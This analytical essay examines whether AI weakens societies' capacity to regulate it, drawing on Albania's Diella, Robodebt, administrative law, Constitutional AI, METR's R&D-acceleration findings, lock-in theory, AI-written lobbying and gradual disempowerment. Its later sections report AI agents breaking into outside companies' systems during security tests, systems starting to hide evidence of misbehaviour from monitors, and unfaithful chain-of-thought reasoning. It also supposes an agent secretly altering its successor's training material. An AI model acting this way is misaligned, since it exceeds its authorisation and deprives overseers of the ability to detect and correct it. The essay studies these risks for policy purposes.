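In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee all public contracts. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). If Diella chose the winning bids, it would be applying rules to cases. For example, if two builders bid to build the same school, it would decide which bid better met the published criteria.

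Diella has much less legal authority than its title suggests. According to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, President Bajram Begaj made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, and avoided calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether this broke the constitution. A human politician therefore answers for whatever Diella does. It is unclear whether Diella has awarded any contract by itself. By February 2026, it was the subject of a lawsuit (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The actor Anila Bisha says the government used her face and voice for Diella without her consent.

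Software can't take bribes, which is an advantage in a country where officials have taken them. But someone still has to write the criteria, enter the bids and maintain the system, and a corrupt official could do any of these dishonestly. For example, if only one company can meet a requirement, that company will win even if the software applies the criteria impartially.

Albania's less famous uses of AI may have more effect on its laws. As a candidate for EU membership, the country has to align its laws with EU law, and the government uses AI to help translate and adapt the texts, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026). The government also plans 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses during debates. It expects them to be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's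 *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. If the assistants go only to members of Rama's party, which won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025, the opposition will have to debate without them.

Such an assistant has no vote, but the experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that it could shift a member's opinion while helping her prepare a speech.

### When applying a rule changes it

An older Australian scheme shows why it matters whether a system applies a rule or changes it. From 2015, the welfare department used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The law based payments on what a person earned each fortnight, but the automated method often divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights.

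A student might earn 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. The software would spread her income evenly over 26 fortnights, at 500 dollars each, so she would appear to have been earning while on benefits. It would then calculate a debt that she didn't owe. By the time the government admitted in 2019 that debts based on this averaging were unlawful, it had pursued more than 400,000 people.

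Parliament had not changed the law, but those people were subject to a different rule. Officials chose the shortcut and the software only did the arithmetic, so this was not a case of AI seizing power. But it shows that a system authorized only to apply a rule can change it in practice if nobody checks the results against the law. It also shows that courts can reverse such a change, though the correction came too late for many people who had already paid.

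### What administrative law can teach

Legislatures have delegated rule-making to people they can't fully supervise for more than a century. A member of Congress doesn't know how much of a chemical is safe in drinking water, so Congress lets an expert agency set the limit. The agency knows more than the people overseeing it, and its aims may drift from theirs. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that AI poses the same two problems and that American administrative law offers ways to handle them.

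The first is to delegate only for a limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and be especially explicit when it delegates a very important question. Caputo suggests that people might likewise keep some decisions for themselves, such as how much risk from an AI system is acceptable or how armed forces may use autonomous weapons.

American law also requires agencies to give reasons for their rules. A judge may not know whether a limit on a chemical is right, but she can check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. The explanation has to be the agency's real reason, not one it made up later. Agencies also have to invite public comments before they make a rule, partly because the people affected often know things that officials don't, just as a trucker may know that a proposed rest stop has no room to park.

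The Department of Transportation's plan looks weak by this standard. According to one employee, the presenter told staff that most of the preamble to a regulation is "word salad". The preamble is where an agency explains its decision and answers the public's comments. If officials decide what they want and then have Gemini write a plausible justification, courts will review reasons that nobody acted on.

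Caputo is optimistic that AI could be easier to oversee than an agency, because researchers can read a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings, but can't observe an official's thoughts. The written reasoning is less reliable than this suggests. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases. Newer models may do better, but a rule requiring AI to give reasons won't help much if those reasons are unreliable.

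Agencies are also easier to hold responsible than AI systems. Congress can cut an agency's budget and question its director under oath, but these sanctions would have little effect on a language model. An AI that writes rules is comparable to an agency only if a named official is responsible for what it does and can lose her job over it. The human system has problems too. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, complains that industry had captured American agencies and that the Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss the heads of most independent ones at will.

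Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and doesn't give a rule for deciding every case, but he does show that delegation to AI can be partial. His examples mostly concern AI companies. He thinks a company might let AI propose the capability level at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, provided the company gives the AI clear guidance and a responsible person accepts or rejects the proposal.

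### How a written principle trains a model

AI companies already delegate part of the work of applying their own rules to AI systems. A developer usually writes down how its chatbot should behave, and then has to train the chatbot to behave that way.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a two-stage way of doing this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each request, and another model judged which one better followed a principle chosen at random from a set of sixteen.

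Those judgements then trained a preference model. The chance that it prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores it gives them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judgements as closely as possible. The chatbot then answers many requests, and a training program strengthens whatever tendencies lead to high scores.

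People wrote the principles, but in the second stage a model interpreted them in each comparison about harm. For example, the principle might be "be honest but kind", and a man might ask whether his novel is good when it isn't. One answer gently tells him the truth, and another only praises the cover. If the grading model consistently rates the second answer higher, the chatbot learns to flatter authors, although no person approved that policy. A judge can shift the meaning of a statute in the same way, but she publishes her decisions and a higher court can overturn them.

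Models now do more of this work. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI researchers described giving a model the company's safety rules and having it write answers that reasoned about them. A second model with access to the same rules graded the answers, so people didn't need to write or label any. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate conversations, write suitable replies and rank possible ones. The company also asks its models for feedback on the document.

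On the ladder, AI drafts training material, applies the company's principles, and makes recommendations about them through its feedback. Changing the principles is still up to Anthropic's staff, who decide what the constitution contains. They can also test a model before release and retrain it if it has learned a fault, such as flattering novelists. But the people who approve the constitution don't read every comparison, and their tests can miss faults they weren't designed to detect.

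### How much of AI research AI does

AI also helps with the rest of the research, such as writing code and running experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading meant doing most of a piece of work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude controlled a quarter of the company's research. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. A model might overrate work that resembles its own or underrate work it finds easy, and readers can't tell from the company's figures which happened.

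The increase is striking, but two data points can support very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a technology spreads, reaches 95% in spring 2027. Neither forecast accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work is going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It describes the model as far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

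Six weeks later an outside group, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, gave a higher estimate than many people had expected. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

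The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR's central figure is that the pace grew by a factor of 1.9, as if the index had been rising by ten points a year and then rose by 19. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and thought AI assistance was probably responsible for most of it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing a promising research question.

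Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

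METR's finding seems to contradict the system card, but both could be right. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9). AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. METR also looked at later data and at models that Anthropic had not released.

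However, METR disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier set of models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the company's public report understated the acceleration in AI development.

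Employees reported a much larger effect. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and METR (2026) had warned in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. But even an accurate 12 would be compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest alone, then

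overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/12)

With f at 55%, the answer is about 2. If AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would still be only 2.2 times, because people would take as long as before on the other 45%. Under these assumptions, a much faster pace would require AI to take on work that people still do.

### The feedback loop

Harari urged haste partly because AI can help make more powerful AI. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on whether each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next one harder.

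Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7, so progress accelerates. But if each needs 1.8 times as much work as the last, the second takes 14.4 months and the third takes 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time.

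METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns and no shortage of computing power or data that would stop progress within a year. This is some evidence for the accelerating case, but METR wasn't confident in its assessment because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. If the acceleration continues, lawmakers will have less time between generations of AI. That would support the Window premise, but it would not show that AI had gained any authority over its own rules.

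### Faster research, broken rules and the power to change them

Public discussion often conflates three claims about AI: that it speeds up its own development, that it sometimes breaks the rules that govern it, and that it has authority to change them. Kornbluh writes that people are worried about AI "slipping out of human control" and then cites METR's finding that Anthropic's research was going faster. But METR found that this was mainly because people had AI assistance, not because AI was working autonomously. A laboratory can work twice as fast while its managers remain fully in charge.

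AI systems broke their rules in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. METR lists among its publications written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

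These incidents show that an agent can break a written limit, but not that it has the authority to change the limit. A driver who speeds breaks the law without changing it, and the police can still fine him. After the intrusions, OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate what had happened and restrict their systems, which they could not have done if the agents had held authority over the companies.

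The comparison with the driver holds only while someone can detect the offence. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent could hide its violations, nobody could enforce the rule. An agent that secretly altered its successor's training material would go further, because the next model would learn different rules that nobody had approved.

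People could also give up this authority even if AI never disobeys them. Suppose a model recommends a change to how its developer trains the next model. The manager responsible doesn't understand the change, but she approves it because the last 40 recommendations worked well. She is still formally in charge and can say no, but if she can't recognise a bad recommendation, requiring her approval only delays the change. According to McCandlish's account of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so managers at Anthropic probably still have colleagues who can explain what a proposed change would do.

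## Whether AI influence could weaken the power to regulate

The Erosion premise is that societies could keep their elections and parliaments and still lose some of their capacity to regulate AI. Similarly, a manager who can no longer judge an AI system's recommendations has lost some control, even if she keeps her job title. The premise matters because AI influence is a reason to regulate early only if it makes later correction harder.

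Suppose a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. For regulation to fix this, parents, doctors or journalists have to notice the problem, voters and politicians have to agree on a rule, a legislature has to pass it, and an agency has to enforce it. If any of these four steps fails, the chatbot stays as it was, so AI could prevent regulation by disrupting only one of them.

| Stage | How AI could weaken it | Whose influence it would be |
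|---|---|---|
| Noticing | People get their news from chatbots that play down AI's faults | The AI's if the slant is an accident of training, the owner's if the company chose it |
| Agreeing | Machine-written letters and fake accounts hide what people want | That of whoever hires or runs the software |
| Passing | AI investors fund candidates, and governments fear losing the industry's taxes | The owners' |
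| Enforcing | Hospitals or banks can't work without a system that broke the law | Often nobody's, because the dependence protects the system without anyone asking |

When an AI company's investors pay for a candidate's advertisements, the influence comes from their money rather than from AI. Tobacco companies used money the same way, and limits on campaign spending would do more to address it than safety tests for chatbots.

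### Persuasive machines and what people notice

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) argues that persuasive AI could reduce people's control over their own future. It supposes that AI systems become more persuasive than, say, 99% of humans and spread without regulation. If these systems then did most of a society's persuading, people's beliefs would come to resemble the views the systems express. Those beliefs would depend on the few people who run the systems, or on the systems' incentives. For example, a company earns more from predictable customers, so its system might encourage beliefs that make customers predictable.

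The truth would protect people less than it does now, because an AI system could quickly produce a story to explain away any awkward fact. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but less reason to prevent those that users won't catch.

The trials in which AI out-argued champion debaters by text suggest that the starting assumption is closer to being true. But a system that can win a typed argument with almost anyone doesn't yet do most of a society's persuading. People also listen to their families and colleagues, most of the effect in those trials faded within a year, and rival systems may promote different views. Burtell and Woodside themselves say AI might persuade less well than people do, because it has no body or first-hand experience and many people distrust the companies behind it.

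A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. An assistant could protect its maker by being slightly too reassuring whenever someone asked whether AI needs new laws, without controlling what people believe in general.

### Models that learn from their own users

A society could also stop noticing its mistakes without anyone trying to persuade it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a feedback loop between people and language models can entrench a false belief. Suppose Anna suspects, on little evidence, that crime in her town is rising, and tells a chatbot so. The company trains its next model on conversations like hers, which makes that model slightly more likely to produce the same claim. Anna takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She becomes more confident, tells the chatbot so, and the cycle repeats.

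Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence, which is noisy but unbiased. The people don't talk to each other, and each treats the AI as an independent source. The group becomes locked into a false belief if

number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI > 1

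A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it one-tenth as much. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the product is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64, and the group eventually finds the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer even though good evidence keeps arriving.

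With millions of users, this condition looks very easy to meet, but only if the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of users grows. An AI that learns from a million people can't give each of them as much weight as an AI that learns from a hundred. If it averages their views, so that their weights add up to 1, the product equals the weight each person gives the AI. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Some people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments seemed to do that, but probably few do on every subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

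They also simulated the process with opinions written in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, as well as the "authority" they consulted. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then revised their own. The researchers tried four topics, including whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. On each, opinions ended up bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

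The simulation shows that the process can happen but gives little evidence of how likely it is. All the participants were copies of one model, were instructed how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence, so the design made some convergence almost inevitable.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically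 significant.

This is weak support for the theory. A new version may attract different tasks or refuse different questions, which would change what people type without changing what they believe. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

The theory does not determine which belief a society would get stuck on. It could be the belief that AI is harmless, or the belief that AI is so dangerous that even useful systems must be banned. Either would weaken the ability to regulate, because a good rule sometimes has to change when the facts do.

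### Letters that nobody wrote

Officials need to know what the public wants before they can act on it, and AI makes it easier to fake public opinion. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted seven to five to reject a plan to phase out gas heaters. The plan would have added $100 to the price of a gas furnace and $50 to the price of a gas water heater, according to ZDNet Korea.

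A Southern California air board received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed pollution rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for lobbying campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Items before the board usually attract a handful of comments. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than 500,000 residents and sent letters only for those who agreed. The district's staff checked with some of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

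Five replies are too few to establish how many of the emails were forged. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At 15%, 3,000 emails would still have been sent in the names of people who hadn't agreed to them.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain, though two changed votes would have passed the plan. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, said CiviClick made "the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored interview. Wilkins adds that it isn't clear which parts of the campaign used AI. Insiders at the district thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, while one member who voted no cited the cost to households.

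The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar campaigns against clean-air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area and for a gas pipeline in North Carolina. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio officials have received seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy, though it isn't clear that AI wrote them.

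People were forging public comments before chatbots existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about internet regulation were fake. AI can word every comment differently, so officials can no longer catch forgeries just by searching for identical text.

In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators treat machine-written letters differently. They sent about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The reply rate for the GPT-3 emails was less than two percentage points lower, and newer models write much better than GPT-3 did. A reply suggests that someone in the office believed the email came from a real constituent, but it doesn't show that the legislator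 changed a vote.

Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 of a more elaborate deception, in which one operator runs a swarm of AI personas. Each persona has its own history and remembers past conversations. The personas join real online communities, learn which messages work there and coordinate to make a fringe opinion seem widely supported. Their posts could also enter the training data of later models, which would reinforce the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. The article is a forecast based on what the technology can do, and it doesn't measure how many such swarms exist.

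Fake public comments can mislead officials, or lead them to ignore their mail and miss what real residents write. If 200 residents write to an agency and software sends 20,000 more letters, the residents' letters make up only about 1% of the total.

The influence in these campaigns comes from whoever pays for them. The clients in California opposed rules on gas, but an AI company could use the same software to oppose rules on AI. Agencies can protect themselves by asking senders to confirm their letters, or by surveying a random sample of residents, which mass emails can't distort. The air district had no rule for excluding AI-generated comments, according to ZDNet Korea, but it could write one.

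### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI's owners have also tried to influence who makes the laws. Two rival networks of super PACs took part in the American midterms of November 2026. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

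| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
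| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of what its money achieved, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The network supporting him spent almost twice as much as the one opposing him, so his defeat is also weak evidence that the industry's money decides elections.

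The victory also brought setbacks, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign-finance observers attributed to AI's unpopularity. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

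Money could still stop laws from passing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one that most Americans want. An industry that can't win over the public may still be able to keep the support of 41 senators. But the Senate set the 60-vote threshold in 1975, long before AI companies began spending on elections, and it would help any well-funded industry. The spending also came from AI's owners, and more than half of it supported stricter rules, so it isn't evidence that AI itself is weakening the power to regulate.

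### Institutions that no longer need people

The owners of AI companies would have more power over legislators if the economy depended on those companies. Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, claims in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) that it already does. He says that people have bet trillions of dollars on AI's success, though he gives no measure of how badly a failure would hurt everyone else. Some legislators are also worried about this dependence. In October 2026, progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if their boom collapses, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS).

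Dependence doesn't always prevent regulation. The American economy depended heavily on its banks in 2008, and Congress still passed a major banking law two years later, though only after a financial crisis in which it rescued the banks.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a deeper kind of dependence. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power:

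1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
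5. Trouble spreads. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people may be unable to influence anything important, perhaps permanently.

AI could weaken the power to regulate without any lies or manipulative chatbots. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. The best historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to give them less say in government.

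A government that relies on AI companies for tax revenue could find it harder to regulate them. If AI companies pay $5 of every $100 the government collects, a safety rule that cuts those payments by a tenth costs it 50 cents. If they pay $60, the same rule costs it $6. Workers would also pay a smaller share of taxes than before, so striking would give them little leverage over the government.

The obvious remedies could make things worse. A government could tax AI companies and share the money among citizens, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

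The theory holds only if AI replaces most human work, which it hasn't done yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. If people keep doing work that AI can't do as well, governments will still need them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. He says it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology usually interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. Those conflicts could stop or reverse the slide, and they might start long before powerful AI arrives, just because people expect it.

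Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that resistance in one area may fail under pressure from the others. People can also resist only while they have something to withhold. On that view, a successful protest in 2026, when the economy still runs on human labour, doesn't show that one would succeed after most people had lost their jobs to AI. Still, such a protest shows that people can notice the danger while they have leverage, and they could use that leverage to keep some of it.

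### The public's response in 2025 and 2026

Concern about AI rose in the United States as use spread, which suggests that AI influence had not already dulled people's ability to notice problems with AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 50% in 2025. Most of the rise came in 2023, the first year of widespread chatbot use, and the figure then stayed about level while the share of adults who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

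Two-thirds of midterm voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argues that AI disinformation again failed to disrupt the election.

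In 2025 Congress also rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and California passed several AI laws despite heavy lobbying, according to *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025). New York passed its law as well. Legislators who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado then won seats in Congress.

This is strong evidence that Americans can still notice problems with AI and that some legislatures can still pass rules, but weaker evidence that the country can agree on what the rules should be. In an August 2026 survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. But only 13% of respondents mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. More worried about the environment, and others about noise or electricity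 bills. A local ban on data centres also need not affect what chatbots say to residents.

AI may also have mattered less to voters than the ballot results suggest. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. In an exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, over half of voters said data centres were a major factor. Both results could be right if people cared about data centres but cared more about something else. Politicians can more safely ignore a popular demand when few people vote on it.

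AI might even strengthen the power to regulate. Sanders and Schneier describe democracies using it to enforce rules more efficiently, catch tax cheats and summarise what constituents tell their legislatures. An agency with too few inspectors could use such tools to read 20,000 public comments, as long as someone checks which came from real people.

### How to recognise erosion

Evidence for the Erosion premise has to show that American lawmaking and enforcement have become worse and that AI is part of the reason, since both often failed before AI had much influence. If the new Congress fails to pass an AI law in 2027, that alone won't prove the premise. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive privacy law, more than ten years after Europe adopted one, and chatbots can't explain most of that delay. Sanders and Schneier also point out that after Congress passed a ban on the video app TikTok,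 it seemed to stop acknowledging the ban.

To find out whether relying on AI makes people less likely to notice its failures, researchers could randomly assign people to follow the news through an AI assistant or through ordinary sources for several months, then test whether they know about well-documented AI failures. If the assistant's users knew less about these failures but as much about other news, that would be a serious warning. Auditors could also check whether a chatbot's answers favor its maker by asking it about bills that would affect that company and about similar bills that would affect only its competitors.

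Agreement would be eroding if the views in letters to officials increasingly differed from those in random-sample surveys, and officials followed the letters. To test whether AI weakens the ability to pass and enforce laws, researchers could compare similar states or countries before and after some came to depend heavily on AI companies. Signs of weakening would include popular bills failing more often in the dependent places, or regulators there declining to punish proven violations because a public service couldn't run without the offender's system.

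Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking slower changes, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. These measures would show how much leverage people were losing, perhaps years before a legislature tried to use its power and failed. A loss of leverage would not mean that the legislature was bound to fail, because people might respond to the measurements by passing a law.

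## Acting early or waiting for evidence of harm

It could take years to find out whether AI is weakening a society's power to regulate it, so governments have to choose between making rules now and waiting. Harari wants them to act before anyone has proven the harm. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, gave the opposite advice at a World Economic Forum meeting in Geneva on 3 May 2023, days after Harari's essay appeared. He said governments shouldn't regulate AI "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening", according to The Sociable, a technology news site.

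Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) reports that Schwarz thought AI "clearly" needed rules and expected spammers to do real damage with it in elections. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft executive warns AI will cause 'real damage' in the wrong hands*, he thought that once harm appeared, lawmakers should ask whether a rule would prevent more harm than good.

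He also pointed out that cars can be dangerous (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft’s chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be ‘used by bad*). The comparison supports both sides. Few people wish a government had banned cars in 1900. But Congress didn't pass a national vehicle safety law until 1966, and by then more than a million Americans had died on the roads.

Schwarz's advice is hard to follow because he didn't say how much harm is "meaningful", or whether one kind of harm justifies rules about another. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they caused real harm, which seems to meet his condition for rules on security testing. But the break-in is little evidence that chatbots are damaging public debate. If that damage comes slowly, there may never be a point when anyone can say it has started.

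### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw the suburbs that would depend on them. Fifty years later the traffic was obvious, but by then many people could reach their jobs only by car.

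Schwarz stresses how little people know about a technology at the start, while Harari stresses the loss of control later. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't favour either view, but if Harari is right, it is worse for AI than it was for cars. People who waited to regulate cars at least learned what cars did. If AI also makes people less likely to notice its faults, they could lose control without learning what they were supposed to learn by waiting.

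Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a legislature could write a rule that expires after three years unless legislators vote to renew it. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to go on working if it had to switch off its AI system.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out when it is better to wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will value it undeveloped.

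Suppose a dam would be worth $50 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $70 million. The valley's average value is $45 million, so building looks slightly better. But if a study next year will reveal which value is right, the government can wait, keep the valley if it is worth $70 million, and otherwise build the dam. On average that gives (70 + 50) / 2 = $60 million. The extra $10 million, less the cost of a year without the dam's electricity, is the option value of waiting. It exists only because the flooding can't be undone; if the valley could be restored for free, the government could build now and change its mind later.

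Both sides can use this argument about AI. A school system that replaces its teachers with AI tutors can't easily get the teachers back, which is a reason to delay adoption and perhaps to pass an early law that slows it down. But a strict licensing law might drive developers abroad, and they might not return if it were repealed, which is a reason to delay the law. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that systems of regulation are harder to change than people expect. So the argument depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse, and that may vary between uses of AI, such as teaching and spam filtering.

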